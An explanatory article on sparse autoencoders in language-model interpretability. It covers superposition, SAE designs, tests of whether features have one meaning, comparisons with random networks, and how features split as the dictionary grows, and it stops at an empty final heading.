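# Properties of Sparse Autoencoder Features and How Far They Hold Across Models

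## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger neural network as a sum of a few parts from a long list. Each part is called a feature, and the whole list is called a dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They have found many thousands of features in language models, including ones that respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal terminology. They have also reported some general properties of these features that, if they hold widely, would make large networks much easier to understand.

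### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and produces a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and in the simplest case each number belongs to one artificial neuron. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one list of activations per token.

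A list of 512 activations is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in 512-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis. Any fixed mixture of neurons, such as "neuron 7 up, neuron 30 down by half as much", is a direction too. Researchers want to find directions that each stand for one recognisable property of the input, so that they can read an activation vector as a short list of properties.

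Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to one recognisable thing is called monosemantic.

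One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any further direction must overlap with at least one of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to compress a list of made-up features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when the features were always active, but kept more of them when they were mostly zero. In a two-dimensional layer, the directions for five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon.

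When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions also look slightly active, an effect Elhage's team call interference. But if features are rare, two of them are seldom active together, and a simple nonlinear step can filter out the weak false signals.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-dimensional layer with two features at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees from the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the axes back separates them perfectly. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in networks that they had forced to use one neuron at a time, where superposition is impossible. Nobody has a complete list of a trained language model's features to count, so superposition in those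 models remains a hypothesis.

### From sparse coding to language models

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, then finding those directions is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. Some of the best-known work on this problem comes from neuroscience. In sparse coding, a few active cells out of many represent each image. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 and 1997 that this can account for the response patterns of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex (recounted in Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

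After the toy-model results, several groups applied the same mathematics to language models. In an interim report, Lee Sharkey and colleagues used an SAE on a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with one layer. Two longer papers followed within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the layer of interest. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer.

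Researchers soon trained SAEs on larger models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2025, Google researchers released SAEs for every layer of the open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

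An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into one number per feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The matrix W_e has one row for each feature. Multiplying it by the shifted vector x − b_d gives each feature a score for how well the vector matches that feature's pattern. Adding the bias b_e raises or lowers each feature's score by a fixed amount, which sets how strong a match the feature needs to activate. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, f_i(x), is the activation of feature i, and it should be zero for most features on most inputs.

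The decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, a unit vector, and b_d is a constant offset. A feature consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction it adds to the reconstruction.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small, on average, over a large collection of activation vectors:

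L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i(x)|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total size of the feature activations, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The network under study does not change while the SAE trains. Training requires no human labels and, in this standard form, no information about the network's output.

Researchers choose the dictionary size, which is the number of features, before training. The sparsity level is the number of features active on one input, which researchers report for this kind of SAE as an average called L0. For a given dictionary size and training method, fewer active features usually mean a worse reconstruction. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no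 better than always guessing the average vector. Even with the 16-million-feature dictionary, Gao and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions worsened its text predictions to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

The L1 penalty is a convenient substitute for counting active features. The decoder directions have length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to match, without making the activations any sparser. Even with this constraint, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features it has otherwise identified correctly. Suppose a single feature is active with a true strength of 1. The loss as a function of its activation a is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

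Newer variants mostly replace the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE, which Gao's team used, keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, so k fixes the sparsity directly and no L1 penalty is needed. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which has a learned threshold for each feature and a penalty on the number of features above their thresholds, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

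*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a hybrid that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs. This fixes the average per input while allowing more features for inputs that need them. A Gated SAE calculates whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct its input several times, using nested portions of the dictionary. Better reconstruction doesn't automatically bring better features. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as those of the TopK and Gated designs at a given sparsity level, but randomly chosen features from all three were about equally easy to interpret.

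### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows why an SAE can work and where it stops working. Three feature directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. This is superposition, because there are three features in two dimensions. The overlap (dot product) between any two directions is −0.5. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement. In this example, both biases are zero and the rows of the encoder equal the decoder directions. The table shows how the SAE processes three inputs.

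| Input | Scores before ReLU | Feature activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | d₁ |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | half of d₁ + d₂ |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | the zero vector |

With one feature active, the interference is negative, ReLU removes it, and recovery is exact. This holds at any strength, so doubling the input doubles the activation. With two features active, each lowers the other's score. The SAE picks the correct pair but gives each feature half its true strength, so the reconstruction is half the true vector. With all three active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. It is also zero when no feature is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

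How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, still independently, that share is 4/7, or about 57%.

The encoder causes the error in the second row. A slower procedure that searched for the sparsest non-negative combination would return the right answer, 1, 1, 0. Bricken and colleagues considered stronger methods like this but chose the simple encoder, partly because the network's own layers do similar computations. They worried that a stronger method might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot access.

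### Five reported properties

Bricken and colleagues reported five properties of the features in their one-layer model, and much of the later research tests one or more of them.

- A feature has a single meaning, so an interpreter could label it once and afterwards watch for it, for instance to notice when a model is dealing with a dangerous subject.
- Setting a feature's activation by hand steers the model's output in a way that fits the label, which would let someone change a specific behaviour without retraining.
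- Features split as the dictionary grows, one broad feature giving way to several narrower ones, so a small dictionary could serve as a summary of a model and a larger one could fill in the detail.
- Matching features appear in SAEs trained on different networks (universality), in which case the work of understanding one model would partly carry over to the next.
- Features connect into larger structures, as when one feature makes a token more likely and that token activates another feature, and an interpreter could follow such links to explain behaviour that takes several steps.

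The list reflects a hope that a network has a manageable set of parts. A feature can have some of these properties without the others. For example, it might have a clear label but no effect on the output, or steer well but appear in only one training run.

### Learned features and underlying features

An SAE produces a set of learned features, but an interpreter usually wants the underlying features, the properties that the studied network itself represents. Cunningham and colleagues used separate notation for the two. They supposed that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown network features, and hoped that for each of these the dictionary would contain a learned feature pointing in nearly the same direction. But the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a particular hidden structure, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders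 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input, by having a direction for every possible vector. Such a dictionary would be maximally sparse but reveal no structure. For the same reason, a dictionary of 16 million features is not evidence that GPT-4 has 16 million features. Some dictionary entries also never fire. Of the 34 million in a dictionary built for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were alive.

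The gap also shows up at ordinary sizes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity level. In one version, some features were far more common than others, as seems true of real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

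When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 features out of 3,200, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. So an SAE can recover the features, but explained variance is a poor guide to whether it has. The percentages probably don't transfer to language models, whose features are unlikely to be random and independent. They are also sensitive to settings. In another synthetic test, which Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 features with k set to 20, but only 23.4% with k set to 50.

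Researchers disagree about whether a real network has one definite set of underlying features. Paulo and Belrose advise treating a dictionary only as a useful way to divide up activation space (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025).

### Facts about the data and facts about the network

A learned feature can be easy to interpret and still reveal little about the network, because activations depend on the input text as well as on what the network does to it. If the word "file" occurs often in the SAE's training text, the SAE may well learn a "file" feature even when the network is untrained.

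Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the weights of their trained model and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. They found many features for single tokens, such as "file", and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. They could not interpret the features that responded to more than a single token, and concluded that training had given the activations richer structure than the text alone would.

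Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored each description by how well it picked out the tokens on which the feature fired. In the smaller models, the random networks scored relatively low, which agrees with the one-layer result. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, although the features still differed in kind, becoming less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers only in the trained networks. A good average score for readable features is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything in particular, at least in larger models.

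Better evidence comes from a feature's effect on later layers. Standard SAE training uses only the activations at one point in the network, so this effect cannot be a by-product of the fit. Researchers can test it by setting a feature to zero, which they call ablation, or by holding it at a high value while the model generates text. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that both changes had effects consistent with the features' labels. This links the features to the network as well as to its data. It does not fully establish how the network works without edits because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues caution, an edit can change an answer through a route that was inactive before the edit.

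## Whether each feature has one meaning

A feature with a single meaning must have high specificity and high sensitivity. Specificity is how often the concept in the feature's label is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present.

A feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a million tokens of text include 1,300 in Arabic script. A feature that fires on 100 of these and on nothing else is perfectly specific, but its sensitivity is below 8%. A feature that fires on all 1,300, and also on 1% of the remaining text, is perfectly sensitive, but only about 12% of the tokens that activate it are Arabic. Arabic is so rare here that a small error rate on everything else swamps it. (Statisticians usually call this kind of specificity "precision".)

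Bricken and colleagues tested specificity most carefully because polysemantic units, which fire for unrelated things, fail that test. Sensitivity matters more to someone using a feature as an alarm. A "harmful request" feature that fires only on harmful requests is still a poor alarm if it misses half of them.

### The Arabic-script feature

Both tests need an independent way to tell whether the concept is present. Bricken's team therefore started with four concepts that a simple program can detect: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters). For a piece of text s, the Arabic detector estimates

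log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

This is positive when s is more likely in Arabic-script writing than in the training data as a whole. It is easy to estimate because Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. The team then chose the feature most active on Arabic script from a dictionary of 4,096.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic script feature fires, about 600 times its overall share. That 81% is an average over all activation levels, and the share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation, so weak activations on other text account for a smaller share of the feature's effect than of the tokens on which it fires. Most of the feature's total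 activation falls on Arabic script.

The Arabic feature is more specific than sensitive. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main feature typically fires only on the second token, while a third feature fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the main feature and the detector was 0.74. Both false alarms and misses lower this figure.

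The detectors make mistakes too. The correlation between feature and detector was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 figure mostly to an overly broad detector, which also responds to hexadecimal strings, although these have their own feature. In all but two of the cases they examined where the DNA feature and its detector disagreed, the text was DNA written in a way the detector did not recognise, for example with spaces.

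No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. The feature's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 of the 512 neurons. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates that neuron. Across the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, Arabic script appears only once. Someone who inspected this model neuron by neuron would probably have missed that it represents Arabic script separately.

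### Blind ratings of features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues had picked these features because they were easy to check. To find out about typical ones, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each unit and then scored:

- his confidence in the interpretation (up to 3 points)
- how well the activating tokens fitted it (up to 5)
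- how well the tokens that the unit made more likely fitted it (up to 3)
- how specific the interpretation was (up to 3)

The highest possible total was 14.

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one sees only the examples that activate them most. Jermyn therefore scored examples from the whole range of activation strengths, using 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. As with the Arabic feature, stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones.

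The gap is very large, but the ratings came from one person, who was also an author. The team had already excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired. It reported that almost none of the very rare features were interpretable.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer captures little about language, so its features might be easy to label only because they are simple. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE were dead, a far lower share than in the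 largest.

Many of the live features stood for concepts that no simple program can detect, such as errors in code, so Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's label matched the text that activated it. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Claude rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features with straightforward meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The text matched the label very well when the feature activated strongly, and less well when it activated weakly. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on similar bridges and other monuments.

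This pattern has several possible explanations. Activation strength may encode the model's confidence, or separate central examples from loosely related ones. The direction the SAE learned, or the feature's label, may be slightly wrong. Overlap with other features could also produce weak false activations. The team found that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

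The larger model's features also covered a wider range of inputs. Templeton's team fed the model the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. The feature for the bridge had the highest average activation in every example. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Features that respond to the same thing across languages are called multilingual, and those that respond to it in both text and images are called multimodal.

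Templeton and colleagues tested one of the more abstract labels, "errors in code", against other explanations. The feature fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, so it could have been a feature for Python, for typing errors or for that particular string. But it also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages and on correctly spelled code that divided by zero, and it did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence. The label fits all of these results, though the team suspects that many other features also represent particular kinds of code error, so this one may not cover them all.

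Scaling Monosemanticity found that for 82% of a random subset of features in its smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A random sample of 100 features was also much easier to interpret than a random sample of 100 neurons, as judged by an automated method rather than human raters.

### Automated interpretation

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers ask a language model to label them and then test the labels. Bricken and colleagues adapted a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons. It works as follows:

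1. Collect 49 short passages for a feature. Some activate it strongly, some weakly, and some are random. Ten contain the feature's favourite tokens in other contexts, so that the model can tell a feature for "the" from a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning.
2. Show the passages to a language model (Claude 2 in this study) with each token's activation on a scale of 0 to 9, and ask for a short description of what the feature responds to.
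3. In a new conversation, give the model only this description and 60 fresh passages of nine tokens each. Ask it to predict the activation of every token, 540 in total.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the feature's score.

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the description is poor or that the model predicts badly. A high score is harder to get by accident, but it depends on the test passages. If most of them activate the feature very strongly, a description that fits only the strongest activations will score well. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by recomputing their scores with only randomly chosen passages, and concluded that their high scores were not caused by using top examples.

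Random passages cause a different problem. A sparse feature is almost always off, so predicting that it never fires can score well, while a few false alarms lower the score a lot. When Bricken's team weighted their test passages to match how often each feature fires, many features' scores fell close to zero. Scores from different test designs are therefore not comparable.

Many later studies use a simpler test, in which a language model reads the description and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that did and 50 that did not, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A description can score 90% on such a test and still be nearly useless for searching ordinary text. Suppose one passage in a thousand activates the feature, and the description is wrong about 10% of the passages that activate it and 10% of those that don't. Then fewer than 1%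 of the passages that fit the description would activate the feature.

### Measuring sensitivity

Automated scores mostly start from examples that activate a feature, so they can miss relevant text that does not activate it. Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was hard to measure at scale, partly because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without written labels, so an imprecise label could not distort the result. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for 10 new passages like them. A feature's sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated it.

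They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they tested did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretation, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee good sensitivity, though severe failures were uncommon among well-labelled features.

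Some generated passages might have failed to activate a feature because they didn't match the meaning of its real examples. To check this, human judges compared passages with the real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

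Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in smaller dictionaries across seven SAE designs. One known cause is that narrower features activate in place of a general feature on some of the inputs that fit its meaning.

These averages exclude many features. The method requires 15 examples from 2 million tokens, which excludes rare features. It also excludes features that often fail to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, possibly because they depend on longer context. In the million-feature SAEs, the two filters removed 79% of the features sampled, so the results mainly describe common features with fairly simple triggers.

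### Readable features from random networks

Readable features don't have to come from what a model has learned, since Heap and colleagues found that the largest trained and random Pythia models had overlapping scores. They compared each trained model with three random ones. One was the model at the start of training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

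They also ran a control that should have had no readable features. It replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different input vector each time it appeared.

The study scored 100 features from each SAE with a test called fuzzing. A language model is given passages with certain tokens marked and uses the feature's description to predict whether the marks are in the right places. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Features from the noise control scored close to 0.5, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features. But features from the random networks scored much closer to those from the trained network than to the control.

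Features that fire on a single word explain much of this, because they are very easy to describe. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, fired on "trainers" whether the word meant coaches, sports shoes or medical simulators.

Heap's team measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In random networks, features that responded to a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

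A random network can preserve sparse structure from its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover z. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such steps could make its inputs look sparser. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in language models.

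The later study describes the earlier one-layer study as a case where automated scores separated trained from random networks, but the results in the earlier study's appendix are more mixed. Human ratings favoured the trained model, but the features of the model with shuffled weights had the higher median automated interpretation score, again because more of them were single-token features. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about the same as ordinary polysemantic neurons. The two studies therefore agree more than their overall scores suggest.

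### Readable features with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared a normal SAE with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random, so the SAE could learn only its decoder and how strong a match each feature needed to fire.

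The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE has 73,728 features, of which 160 are active on average. The probing test measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story, where a score of 0.5 is chance. The editing test measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

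| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretation, the SAE with nearly random directions had an average accuracy of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. This comparison used 200 features per SAE and a single training run. The SAE with nearly random directions also had features for abstract themes, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

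A "nearly random" direction can still change considerably. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so it can be a mixture of 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts anything useful. This isn't enough to match an underlying feature closely, because in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts within 37 degrees of a given feature is practically zero. Korznikov's team also tightened the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

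In both versions with restricted decoder directions, the encoder was still free to learn. Automated interpretation is based only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. These versions therefore show that a feature can have a readable firing pattern without an accurate decoder direction, but not that a random firing rule would be just as readable. The SAE with random encoder weights tests the effect of a random firing rule more directly. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though even that share is surprisingly high.

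The claim that the restricted SAEs "match" the fully trained one is also slightly overstated. No single restricted version matched it on everything. Across two models and several layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. But the differences were often small, and they should be large if these tests can establish that features are meaningful.

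Korznikov and colleagues argue that individual SAE features need to be meaningful because researchers label and steer them individually. This answers another possible objection, that features might carry meaning in groups and so it is unfair to judge them one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with the best five features together, and the best restricted SAE scored only 3% to 8% lower, in relative terms, than the fully trained one. They present these arguments and results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

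### What a high score establishes

A high automated score is good evidence that a description predicts when a feature fires, at least on text like the test passages. That makes the description useful for browsing a dictionary or choosing features for closer study. Automated scores and human ratings also both support the claim that SAE features are easier to read than neurons in the same network. But since random networks give readable features too, an SAE on a trained network should at least score higher than the same kind of SAE on a random one, preferably on features that respond to more than one token.

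Even when a feature has a good description, the network may not use it. Shi and colleagues treat a good verbal description and a change in the output after an edit as evidence for claims of different strength. Bricken and colleagues took a step toward testing use by checking descriptions against a feature's output as well as its input. Claude used each description to predict which tokens the feature would make more likely to come next. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features, 53% for its neurons and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled model's features. The shuffled model had done better than the trained one when the test covered only when features fire.

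## How features split as the dictionary grows

When a broad feature splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, the narrow features may be finer details of what the network represents, or they may be a by-product of how SAEs are trained. If they are a by-product, a larger dictionary is not necessarily a better description of the network.

### The base64 features

In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. In the dictionary with 4,096 features, three features together covered these strings. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ASCII text. The team worked out the third feature's rule after noticing that it fired strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more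 base64 features.

The letter and digit features also affect the output differently. Both favour mostly the same next tokens, but the digit feature favours digits far less. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The split therefore follows a distinction that the model uses in its predictions and that the broad feature did not show.

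Features for ordinary words split in the same way. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes general words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary has one version for machine-learning text, which raises the likelihood of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra and topology, which raises the likelihood of "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the team's dictionaries has over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts.

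Splitting also explained some features that had looked like errors. The smallest dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features seemed unnecessary in this layer because the model could have made the same predictions without it. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output.

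### Linking features across sizes

To trace which features split into which, Bricken's team compared their activations. Cosine similarity calculated over all tokens would miss many links. Suppose a narrow feature fires on a tenth of the tokens that activate a broad one and on no others, and both always fire with strength 1. Their similarity is then √0.1, or about 0.32. The team therefore calculated the similarity twice, once on the tokens that activate the first feature and once on those that activate the second, and kept the higher value, which in this example is 1, from the narrow feature's tokens.

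They linked two features if this value was above about 0.4. They chose that threshold to make the map readable, so the number of links has no particular meaning.

A feature in a larger dictionary can have more than one parent, so the map is not a tree. A small dictionary might have one feature for the token "the" and another for mathematical text. A larger dictionary's feature for "the" in mathematical text overlaps with both, so it is as much a merger of the two as a fragment of either. The team's map of technical writing starts with three features in the smallest dictionary, and features both split and merge as the dictionary grows.

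### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet's features also split. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million features, two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million. But some features in the larger dictionaries did not appear to have split from any feature in a smaller one. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features, but none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them.

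A concept's frequency in the training text largely determines whether it has its own feature. Templeton's team checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features.

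Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

### Blurred features or combined ones

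Bricken and colleagues suggested that a network has a large set of fine-grained underlying features, with similar ones packed closely together. A small dictionary doesn't have room for all of them, so it combines each cluster into one feature. Larger dictionaries come closer to the full set. If this is right, researchers don't need to find the correct dictionary size, because every size describes the features usefully at some level of detail.

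The alternative is that the underlying features are broad, and large dictionaries combine them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe any coloured shape with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" feature.

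The standard training loss is lower with features for the nine combinations than with separate features for colour and shape. Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1. With separate features, the total activation is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between "blue" and "square" reconstructs the same vector exactly with an activation of √2, about 1.41, so the L1 penalty is 29% lower. This happens even if colour and shape are independent.

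Similar arithmetic applies when one concept is a special case of another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary under the L1 loss, no feature fires only when another feature is active. "Base64" and "digits in base64" therefore can't both be features of an optimal dictionary if the first fires on all base64 text. The general feature has to split or stop firing on some of its cases, which is called absorption. This would happen even if the network represented the general and special cases separately, so splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

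Dorrell shows that the loss pushes an extremely wide dictionary towards having a separate feature for each direction in the data, the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described. Shi and colleagues describe a data distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two features.

The strength of the sparsity penalty affects whether the number of features keeps growing with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks trained on three simple logic tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be. With a moderate penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the size of the layer. With a penalty at least ten times weaker, the number kept growing. Stronger pressure for sparsity therefore does not always cause more splitting,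 at least in networks this small.

Blurring and combination both predict that split features will point in similar directions: blurring because the features have similar effects on the model, and combination because they share a component, such as "blue" in "blue square" and "blue circle". Clusters of similar directions therefore can't show which explanation is right.

### Continuous values

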